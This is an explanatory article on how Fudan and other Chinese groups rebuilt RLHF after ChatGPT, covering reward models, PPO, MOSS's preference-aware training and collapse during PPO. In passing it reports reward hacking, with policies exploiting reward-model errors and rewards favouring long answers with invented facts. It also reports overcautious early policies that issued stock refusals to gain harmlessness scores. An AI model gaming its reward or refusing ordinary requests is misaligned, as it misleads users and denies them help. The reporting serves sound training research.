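# How Chinese Teams Rebuilt RLHF After ChatGPT

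## What recipe for learning from human feedback had OpenAI and Anthropic published?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic described how to do this for general-purpose assistants in papers published in 2021 and 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, several Chinese universities and companies tried to implement the method themselves. They included Fudan University in Shanghai, the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and the Qwen team at Alibaba.

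Chinese teams had no published instructions for building ChatGPT itself. In late February 2023, Qiu Xipeng, a computer scientist at Fudan, told a Chinese news site that OpenAI had not made its technical details public, so people doubted whether China could develop a similar model. Asia News Network reported his remarks in *First Chinese AI chatbot MOSS to be made open source* (2023). Qiu had a stake in the question, since his group had opened its own chatbot, MOSS, to public testing six days earlier.

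OpenAI and Anthropic had published the general method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes at length InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Anthropic described its work in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Chinese researchers took ChatGPT to have been trained in much the same way. *MOSS*, the Fudan group's paper on its chatbot (Sun, Zhang and colleagues), describes ChatGPT's training after pre-training as the same three steps that Ouyang and colleagues use, but lists its size and pre-training data as "unknown".

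The table below runs from ChatGPT to *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), the paper on the RLHF system behind Zhipu's ChatGLM chatbot. It includes *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a Fudan study with co-authors from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exact release dates come from Sun and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 20 February 2023 | Fudan opens MOSS to public testing |
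| 24 February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA, a family of pre-trained models |
| 13 March 2023 | ChatGLM appears |
| 11 April 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen appears |
| 15 June 2023 | Baichuan's first model appears |
| July 2023 | *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2, itself trained with human feedback |
| April 2024 | *ChatGLM-RLHF* |

Models came out well before any account of how their makers had trained them. The comparison table in the MOSS paper still lists ChatGLM's fine-tuning data, reward model and alignment method as "unknown", although the journal accepted the paper in March 2024, a year after ChatGLM's release. For most of this period, the detailed descriptions that teams could work from were American.

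### From example answers to a reward model

The recipe starts from a language model pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Such a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective as before. But good written answers are expensive, and they contain no examples of what to avoid. Askell and colleagues compared imitation with learning from ranked pairs over a range of tasks. Learning from ranked pairs did much better on tasks where quality came in degrees, such as summarizing an article, but the two methods did about equally well where an answer was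 simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them. Most of what people ask of an assistant is more like summarization, which is a decent argument for going beyond SFT.

The next stage therefore trains a reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model). This is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each holding two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The labels carry no absolute scores, so the loss works on the difference between two scores:

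$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between their scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose $y_w$. Askell and colleagues write the loss as $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}})$, which is the same expression rearranged.

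Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same results, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all the scores so that their labellers' own written answers average zero.

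### Reinforcement learning with four models

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the labellers. The language model, now under the name of policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. A policy that optimises against it hard enough will drift into answers that score well and that people don't like. Both companies therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

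$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The deduction is called the KL penalty because the averaged log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, if the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does, the log-ratios add up to about 19. With $\beta$ at 0.02, OpenAI's value, the answer loses 0.38 points of reward.

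To maximise this reward, both companies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists three components of an RLHF system: the language model, the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm. But running PPO takes four models, and their sizes in the InstructGPT work give a sense of the hardware required.

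| Model | What it does during PPO | Does it change? | Size in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Same as the policy |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No | 6 billion |
| Critic | Predicts, token by token, the reward still to come | Yes | 6 billion |

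One round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, which gives the KL penalty at that token.
3. The critic predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing the predictions with the rewards that followed gives each token's advantage, which is how much better that choice of token turned out than the critic had predicted.
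4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A second update improves the critic's predictions.
5. The system discards the answers, and the updated policy writes new ones.

The policy chooses hundreds of tokens but gets a reward only at the end of the answer, so a critic estimates the expected reward partway through. Without that estimate, every token in a good answer would get equal credit, including the bad ones.

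What makes the algorithm "proximal" is a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the batch, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, as in InstructGPT, making a good token more probable improves the objective until it is 1.2 times as probable as before. Beyond that the objective is flat and the incentive stops. For a bad token the corresponding limit is 0.8 times.

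Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but they use different reference points. Clipping compares the policy with the version of itself that wrote the current batch. InstructGPT's training ran to about 500 batches, and 500 small steps in one direction can still take the policy far from the SFT model it started as. The KL penalty is always measured from that SFT model, so it keeps growing as the steps accumulate.

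All this takes a lot of memory and computation. A model of 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the largest InstructGPT policy and its reference model need 700 gigabytes before counting the working memory for training. The weights of four models of 7 billion parameters still take 56 gigabytes, and the policy and the critic each need several times their own size in additional memory for gradients and optimiser state. Training also has to keep generating new answers, because they can't be stockpiled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes PPO's heavy computation to the repeated cycle of sampling, policy updates and value estimation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises PPO for needing so many freshly generated answers.

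### OpenAI's version

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the training data was noisy. A reward model predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings it had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. What it learned therefore generalised beyond particular contractors, at least to others whom OpenAI had recruited and instructed in the same way.

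Ouyang and colleagues used 12,725 training prompts for SFT. Labellers wrote 11,295 of them, and the rest came from customers using OpenAI's web interface. They trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. PPO used another 31,144 customer prompts and needed no human labels, since the reward model scored the outputs.

The number of reward-model prompts understates the amount of data, because labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each. Four ranked answers give six preference pairs and nine give 36, so the total must be between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. Pairs from the same prompt shared answers, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer appeared in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one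 prompt in the same batch, which also saved computation because the model processed each answer only once.

The team used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for every size of policy. Reward models of 175 billion parameters sometimes reached a lower error, but their training was less stable, and a critic of that size would have made PPO require far more compute. The PPO runs covered 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one answer each) in batches of 512. Human ratings were poor with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

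PPO also damaged abilities that the base model had possessed. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when given worked examples, and the same model after plain PPO scored 52.0. French-to-English translation fell as well. OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning, adding a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

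The added term rewards the policy for still predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8. It brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9 and barely changed labellers' preferences. When the researchers instead strengthened the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its usual value, the drops in benchmark scores remained. The fix requires the pre-training data, which a team that starts from somebody else's model may not have.

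In the paper's best-known result, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to steer it. These figures reflect the combined effect of SFT and PPO. A better measure of what reinforcement learning contributed is the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. That margin is large, but it was measured with the kinds of prompts and labellers OpenAI used, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The paper mentions that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, but its results did not show how many Chinese comparisons a Chinese assistant would need.

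### Anthropic's version

Much of the field adopted the vocabulary of Askell and colleagues, who define an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Roughly, this means that it tries to do what the user asks, gives accurate information with a fair statement of its uncertainty, and refuses to assist in dangerous acts. They admit that these terms are vague and can conflict. They also warn that the training techniques work for any choice of values, so someone could use them to build systems for censorship or oppression.

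The paper covers how to get more out of scarce preference data, but not reinforcement learning. Its main proposal is an extra stage called preference-model pre-training, in which the reward model trains on millions of cheaper comparisons from public websites before it sees any expensive human ones. These come from Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments that readers had voted up or down, and from Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. With 500 human comparisons, this stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters, and with 5,000 it still helped somewhat.

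This stage worked better when the researchers replaced the ranking of each pair of texts with two separate training examples, one teaching the model to prefer the label "good" over "bad" for the better text, and the other teaching the reverse for the worse text. After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than with the ranked version. Their explanation is that a model that has learned one website's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another. They also added a plain language-modelling term to the loss at this stage, applied to the better text of each pair, so that the reward model learned to produce the good text as well as to score it.

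Bai and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Instead of using OpenAI's SFT stage, they started from a model trained to behave as though a long prompt of example conversations always came before the user's question. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. Anthropic gave them little instruction on what "helpful" or "harmful" meant, so its researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same reply only about 63% of the time.

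The paper's most distinctive practice is online training. A reward model is least reliable on very good answers because it has seen few of them, and PPO pushes the policy toward such answers. So for about five weeks, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest policies, and about once a week it trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, the researchers trained two policies on comparison sets of equal size, one with only the earliest data and one with an even mixture that included the online comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This result is a reason to run RLHF continuously with labellers on hand, which is a bigger commitment than buying one batch of labels.

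The two companies disagreed about the KL penalty. Anthropic set its coefficient at 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. The penalty was small in Anthropic's own runs. The divergence usually stayed under 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points, and a gap of 0.1 between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5%. But OpenAI had measured poor results without a penalty. The two teams had different base models, starting points and data, and neither paper establishes which difference was responsible. Fudan's researchers later disputed Anthropic's view.

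Model size gave Chinese readers another reason for caution. After RLHF, Anthropic's 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on standard language tests that gave no worked examples, while its models under about 10 billion parameters did worse. Bai and colleagues warn that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Conclusions drawn from large models could also be wrong for small ones, such as the first Baichuan model, with 7 billion parameters, and the first ChatGLM, with 6 billion.

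### The HH-RLHF data

Alongside the paper, Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons on GitHub as hh-rlhf and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Over the whole project, crowdworkers had produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Sun and colleagues name the cost of annotation as one of the two main obstacles to using RLHF, so a large, free set of human preferences was very valuable to a university group.

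The way the data was collected limited it. The crowdworkers were mostly in the United States and wrote in English. In the harmlessness conversations, their task was to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two replies, which steered each conversation toward more harmful replies. The data therefore holds many examples of what a model should not produce and few thoughtful answers to dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues saw the effect in some of their earlier policies, which gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who had expressed mild displeasure, because a stock refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score. They partly corrected this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to collect the data differently.

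### What the papers left out

OpenAI published samples of its models' output on public benchmarks, but did not release its labellers' rankings. The paper gives the number of prompts used to train the reward model, 33,207, but without the rankings other teams could not train one on OpenAI's data. Anthropic's data release partly made up for the missing rankings, but only in English. GPT-3 was available only as a paid service, and according to Asia News Network, Qiu complained that foreign companies either offered such models through an interface or did not open them to China at all.

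Neither company released the software that ran PPO on its largest models. The formulas above fit on a page, but the software is much larger because it has to spread four models over many machines and switch constantly between writing answers and training on them, without spending most of its time waiting. According to the contributions list in Askell and colleagues, much of Anthropic's technical staff worked on efficient distributed training and sampling.

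The papers gave the least detail about how training fails. Ouyang and colleagues report the settings that worked, with some useful sweeps around them, and mention that very large reward models could be unstable. Bai and colleagues note in a figure caption that they cut some runs short "as they became unstable" and that smaller models were harder to stabilise, probably because the reward model had learned from the output of a much larger one. They also tested for a slower kind of failure by splitting the comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against only one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models gave the policy rising scores. After that, the one used in training kept giving higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. The experiment shows that reward alone is not a reliable measure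 of progress, but it is much less help in deciding which of a dozen settings to change after a run collapses. Sun and colleagues judged RLHF too sensitive to its settings to be practical and chose a different method for MOSS.

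## Did Fudan's MOSS chatbot use RLHF?

No, the Fudan team trained MOSS to imitate conversations written by OpenAI's models, then tried a further stage of its own design in place of reinforcement learning. On the project's launch page, *MOSS* (2023), the developers wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, while MOSS "learns by talking to human and other AI models". A year later, Sun and colleagues wrote that MOSS had performed well without human annotation or reinforcement learning algorithms. The team did run PPO once for comparison, and a separate Fudan project published its PPO code under the name MOSS-RLHF, so the confusion is understandable.

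### The public test

The team named MOSS after a quantum computer in the Chinese science fiction film *The Wandering Earth* and opened it to the public on Monday 20 February 2023. Testers needed an invitation code, and many got only a notice that the server was overloaded, according to Qian's *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* (2023). Reports disagree about when the site crashed. NDTV's *ChatGPT-Like Platform In China Crashes Just After Launch, Team Apologises* (2023) puts the crash hours after the launch, while TechNode's *Fudan University's ChatGPT-like platform MOSS crashes due to high demand* (2023) puts it a day after. The overload notices Qian describes appeared on Monday, which supports the earlier time. On Tuesday the team apologised and called MOSS "a very immature model".

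The servers could handle tens of thousands of users at most, according to SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023). But the team mainly wanted data from the test. The MOSS launch page describes the February version as a release "to collect user data", and it asked users to press "like" or "dislike" under each answer. Those clicks would have been a kind of human feedback, but the pipeline in the later paper doesn't use them, only the prompts that people typed.

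The February version had an English interface and handled Chinese badly. The developers told Lin (2023), in *Q&A with MOSS artificial intelligence research team*, that their first goal was to test whether their technical approach worked, and that there were many good public datasets in English but few in Chinese. They hoped to release the model as open source around the end of March. By April, Qiu was promising to release it in the middle of that month, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). The team released the code, some of the data and several models on 21 April.

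### Conversations written by OpenAI's models

MOSS's developers built the 16-billion-parameter model from CodeGen-16B-mono, a code-writing model from the American company Salesforce. They chose it because its training text was close to the mixture they wanted. According to the page for *moss-moon-003-base* on Hugging Face, a website where the group shares its models as OpenMOSS, the team added about 100 billion tokens of Chinese and 20 billion of English, bringing the total to about 700 billion. So more than four-fifths of MOSS's training text had gone into CodeGen before Fudan's work began. Fudan's stage still took two months on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, with computing power supplied by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

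The next step in OpenAI's method was to pay people to write example answers. A university lab could not afford many of these, so the team used OpenAI's models to write them.

Sun and colleagues began with 188 handwritten seed prompts in English and Chinese, 130 about helpfulness and 58 about honesty. They used "honesty" mostly to mean that the assistant should know facts about itself, such as its name and developer, which is much narrower than Anthropic's definition. The team then gave eight questions to text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold access to, and asked it for eight more. Repeating this with different examples produced over a million prompts. The new prompts tended to drift from the originals, so for the first 50 rounds the team took examples only from the handwritten set.

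To train the assistant to be harmless, the team needed prompts likely to draw bad answers from it. Text-davinci-003 tended not to write such prompts because OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. The team used 38,873 of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, which people had written to provoke a model into harmful output. These were all in English, so the first training set had no Chinese prompts for harmlessness, though it had nearly 600,000 for the other two aims.

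Starting from about 1.2 million prompts, the team used text-davinci-003 to write conversations of up to ten turns, including both the user's and the assistant's messages. The team's instructions described the assistant as MOSS, a character born in Shanghai on 7 February 2023 who gives detailed, well-organised replies, stays polite and explains its refusals. They described the user as someone who writes briefly and asks increasingly deep follow-up questions. The team then used SFT on these conversations to produce the version that the public tested in February.

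### Prompts from real users

The public test yielded about 100,000 prompts after the team removed duplicates and very short entries. The team chose about 10,000 of them, by frequency and difficulty, as new seeds and repeated the procedure. This time they generated the conversations with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which had just become available to developers. They gave it separate instructions for the user's side and the assistant's side, and it produced a second set of about 1.1 million conversations. SFT on these conversations produced the model the paper calls MOSS-SFT.

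The tables in Sun and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that this second set has the same distribution as real users' requests. Role-playing made up 5% of users' prompts but 23% of the training conversations. Open questions made up 53% of users' prompts, but the training set has no category for them. The two tables use somewhat different categories, so they can't be compared exactly, and choosing seeds partly by difficulty would shift the mixture anyway. The real prompts did make the model much better, however. On 1,200 user prompts kept out of training, MOSS-SFT beat the February version about 70% of the time.

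MOSS-SFT lost to gpt-3.5-turbo on 41.25% of the same prompts and won or tied on the rest. That is respectable for a 16-billion-parameter model, though Sun and colleagues do not say whether people or another model chose the winners. They also give no such comparison for the model from the final stage.

By this point, RLHF had indirectly influenced MOSS a good deal. OpenAI had used human preferences to shape how ChatGPT answers, and MOSS-SFT learned to reproduce answers from the model behind ChatGPT. The claim that MOSS needed no human annotation is accurate for Fudan's own spending, but OpenAI had paid for the labels that influenced the model MOSS learned from.

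### A preference model with 96.6% accuracy

For the last stage, the team built a reward model without human judgements and called it a preference model. It generated another 113,000 conversations and collected six alternatives for the final reply in each. Four came from older OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001), one from gpt-3.5-turbo and one from MOSS-SFT. GPT-4 picked the better reply in each of the 15 possible pairs per conversation, producing about 1.7 million preference pairs. The preference model started as a copy of MOSS-SFT, and the team trained it with the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model.

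MOSS's reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of the pairs kept for validation, while OpenAI's had predicted its labellers' choices only about 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the large differences in quality between the six models, which made most of the pairs easy to judge.

The preference model could have scored 96.6% without learning anything about which of two good answers is better. Of the 15 pairs for each conversation, 14 include at least one reply from the four older models, and only one compares the two modern chatbots, gpt-3.5-turbo and MOSS-SFT. A model that got those 14 right and guessed at random on the last would average 14.5 out of 15, or 96.7%. The real model's errors probably didn't follow this exact pattern, and the paper gives no breakdown by pair.

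The team chose such unequal models because, in early experiments, systems such as gpt-3.5-turbo could hardly tell which of several answers from the same SFT model was best. Replies from different models were easier to rank. But the reward model later has to compare similar answers. In PPO it scores many answers from one policy, and in Fudan's alternative it scored answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had written for the SFT data. A reward model trained on replies from unequal models could also rank many of them correctly by recognising the style of the weaker systems, which would be of little use when all the answers come from one source.

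### Preference-aware training

The team used preference-aware training (PAT) instead of reinforcement learning. PAT turns the preference model's scores into text so that ordinary fine-tuning can use them.

1. The team took 100,000 conversations from its SFT data, and the preference model scored the last reply in each.
2. It sorted the replies by score into six groups and labelled the groups 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.
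3. It inserted the label in front of each reply and fine-tuned MOSS-SFT on the result for two passes, using the same next-token objective as before.
4. When a user talks to the finished model, the software always inserts the label for 100 before the model starts to write.

In the paper's example, a user asks what MOSS can do. The tag "quality: 60" follows the marker that opens MOSS's turn, and then comes a reply offering to answer questions and provide definitions. From many such examples, the model learns what kind of reply usually follows a 60 or a 100. Poor answers become useful because the model learns to associate them with low scores and to avoid imitating them when the score is high. The idea descends from Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning technique that reuses an agent's failed attempts by relabelling them with the goals they happened to reach.

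Bayes' rule shows how far the method can move a model. If the model learns the labelled data perfectly, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ under the top label is

$$\pi(y \mid x, s{=}100) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(s{=}100 \mid x, y)}{p(s{=}100 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is how often the answer occurs in the data under any label, $p(s{=}100 \mid x,y)$ is the chance that this answer gets the top label, and $p(s{=}100 \mid x)$ is the share of all answers to the prompt that get it. Suppose a tenth of the answers to some prompt earn a 100. Asking for the top label then makes each of those answers ten times as probable and removes the others. No answer can gain more than that.

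PPO has no such limit. It can keep raising the probability of a strange but high-scoring answer until the KL penalty stops it. PAT is therefore less likely to produce a policy that exploits errors in the reward model, which may matter when the reward model is as unproven as this one. But PAT only selects among the kinds of answer already in the data. MOSS's data came from gpt-3.5-turbo, so at best PAT could teach MOSS to write answers like gpt-3.5-turbo's better ones.

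Sun and colleagues chose PAT for practical reasons. One alternative, rejection sampling, multiplies the computation needed for every reply, because the model writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Another, PPO, is sensitive to its settings and needs extra models in memory. The team had chosen MOSS's size so that it could fine-tune the model on one machine with eight A100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 256 gigabytes for MOSS. PPO with a critic as large as the policy would double that, and the frozen reference and preference models would add another 64, for a total of 576 gigabytes before the policy generates any text. PAT needs the same memory as SFT, because the preference model can score the data beforehand.

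### The comparison with PPO

To test their substitute, PAT, the researchers also fine-tuned MOSS-SFT with PPO, using the same preference model and prompts. Even this version, MOSS-PPO, was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense, because the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than humans. Its settings partly followed InstructGPT's.

| | MOSS-PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | GPT-4 | About 40 contractors |
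| Policy | 16 billion parameters | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion |
| Clipping range, $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient, $\beta$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Batch size | 32 | 512 |
| Training prompts | 100,000, one pass | 31,144, about eight passes |
| Added pre-training term | None | $\gamma$ = 27.8 |

Using the same $\beta$ does not necessarily have the same effect, because the KL penalty's influence depends on its size relative to the rewards. A preference model trained on easy pairs learns to spread its scores widely, since wider gaps reduce its loss. The paper plots the scores on an axis from −10 to 10. If OpenAI's rewards covered a narrower range, as its reward model's much lower accuracy suggests, the same coefficient restrained MOSS-PPO less. A batch of 32 answers also gives a noisier estimate of the direction in which to update the model than a batch of 512.

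MOSS-PPO and the PAT model both did better than MOSS-SFT on the 1,200 user prompts, and Sun and colleagues describe the two as comparable to each other. The gains were modest, with no model winning more than 41.5% of the prompts in any of the three comparisons. Neither method's win rate against MOSS-SFT exceeded its loss rate by more than 14.5 percentage points. If each tie counts as half a win, each method beat MOSS-SFT at most about 57% of the time. The largest InstructGPT model beat its own SFT version about 73% of the time, although OpenAI used different prompts and human judges.

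There are at least two plausible reasons for the smaller gain. The preference model may have been poor at ranking good answers, which would have given both PPO and PAT little useful signal. Or MOSS-SFT may have had less room to improve than a model trained on contractors' answers, because it had already learned from ChatGPT's model. The experiment can't distinguish between these, but I think the preference model is the more likely reason, given how it was built.

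The claim that PAT matches PPO also rests on a single PPO configuration. The researchers had rejected PPO as hard to tune, so one untuned run is weak evidence of how well it can perform. With 1,200 prompts, a gap of less than about five percentage points between wins and losses is within sampling error, so the test could have missed a small advantage for either method.

### Which models came out

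On 30 March 2023, OpenMOSS promised on the MOSS launch page to publish a technical report and to release four kinds of checkpoint (saved copies of a model's parameters) in April: the base model, the SFT model, the preference model and the final model. It released the base model and *moss-moon-003-sft*, along with compressed versions for smaller machines and *moss-moon-003-sft-plugin*, which was trained to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools. The report eventually became the journal paper on MOSS.

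The preference model and the final models did not appear with them. In August 2026, more than three years after the promised date, the OpenMOSS page for the base model still listed them as coming "in the near future". In the project's README as of September 2026, Sun and colleagues reported releasing all the SFT conversations but still listed the preference data as forthcoming. The size of the preference data is also uncertain. The OpenMOSS page gives about 180,000 conversations with replies from MOSS-SFT, while the paper gives 113,000 with replies from six models.

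Without those files, outside researchers can't break down the 96.6% by pair or rerun the comparison between PAT and PPO. The MOSS models available for download in April 2023 had gone through only SFT, not PAT or PPO.

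## Why did PPO training collapse in Fudan's experiments?

PPO training collapsed because the reward model overrated certain ways of writing, and PPO trained the policy to use them more and more often. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (July 2023) calls this pattern collapse. The reward kept rising and the training loss settled down even though the answers did not get better, so those two metrics alone did not reveal the problem.

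### A separate project from MOSS

Sun and colleagues had run PPO once, to test their substitute for it. The July study was entirely about PPO and has 27 authors, from Fudan's natural language processing group and ByteDance. *MOSS-RLHF*, the project's web page, lists four Fudan researchers first: Zheng Rui, Dou Shihan, Gao Songyang and Gui Tao. The other authors include Sun Tianxiang and Qiu Xipeng from the MOSS project, so the two efforts shared some people. But *Delve into PPO*, the version for a workshop at the NeurIPS 2023 machine learning conference, lists 19 authors, and neither Sun nor Qiu is among them.

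The project got its name from a plan to join the two efforts. Jiqizhixin's *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023), an enthusiastic launch article on a Chinese technology site, said the team would add its version of PPO to MOSS and release the result as MOSS-RLHF. The code repository, also called *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists only 7-billion-parameter models that the team built on Meta's LLaMA and does not include the 16-billion-parameter MOSS.

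Zheng and colleagues released their PPO code, along with Chinese and English reward models, to make RLHF cheaper to try. A group new to PPO could spend a lot of computing time on failed runs, and it needed preference pairs before it could start. Other groups could reuse the reward models instead of paying for new labels.

### The models and the data

The team trained one reward model for each language.

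| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B | OpenChineseLLaMA, which is LLaMA-7B with further pre-training on Chinese text |
| Source of preference pairs | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 39,000 pairs labelled by hired annotators |
| Pairs used for training | 160,000 | 30,000 |
| Helpful / harmless pairs in training | 118,000 / 42,000 | 24,000 / 6,000 |
| Pairs used for testing | About 1,000 | 3,000 |

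The paper's formula for the reward model's pairwise loss lacks the minus sign in front of the logarithm, so minimising it as printed would teach the model to give the worse answer a higher score. The follow-up, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), prints the same loss with the minus sign. The first paper also adds a language-modelling term on the preferred answer, as Anthropic had done, and this term appears to have the wrong sign too. These are probably slips in the write-up, because a model trained on the printed loss would have disagreed with the labellers most of the time, whereas Fudan's reward models broadly agreed with them.

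To prepare for PPO, the team fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA on a million instruction examples, including 600,000 multi-turn conversations. Two copies of this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model became the policy and the reference model, and the critic started as a copy of the reward model. The prompts were 20,000 "helpful" queries and 8,000 "harmless" ones, which test whether the model avoids harmful answers. The policy generated 128 answers at a time, and the updates used them in batches of 32.

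Most of the PPO experiments used a random subset of the Chinese data, and the team stopped each run once they had learned enough to compare methods. The evidence on collapse therefore comes mainly from one Chinese model of one size. Other researchers can't repeat those runs exactly because the team didn't release the Chinese SFT model. *MOSS-RLHF* attributes this to limitations but doesn't specify them.

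### Answers that fooled the reward models

The team looked at several Chinese test pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed most. In these pairs, the model had scored a notably longer answer higher, usually one with some invented facts. In one pair, the question was who Zou Kai is. The annotator preferred a short, accurate reply that described him as a gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988, a former member of the national team, and a world and Olympic champion. The reward model gave a much higher score to a reply that falsely claimed he was born in Hunan in 1981, competed at the 2000 Sydney Olympics and had won more titles than anyone else in Chinese gymnastics.

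The English reward model tended to give lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. For example, one user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The crowdworker preferred a reply that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently described kleicha as a porridge. The crowdworker's choice was also a poor answer, since it asked whether the user expected an alcoholic drink. A label on a pair like this teaches the model little about good answers, and Fudan's second study deals with such unreliable labels at length.

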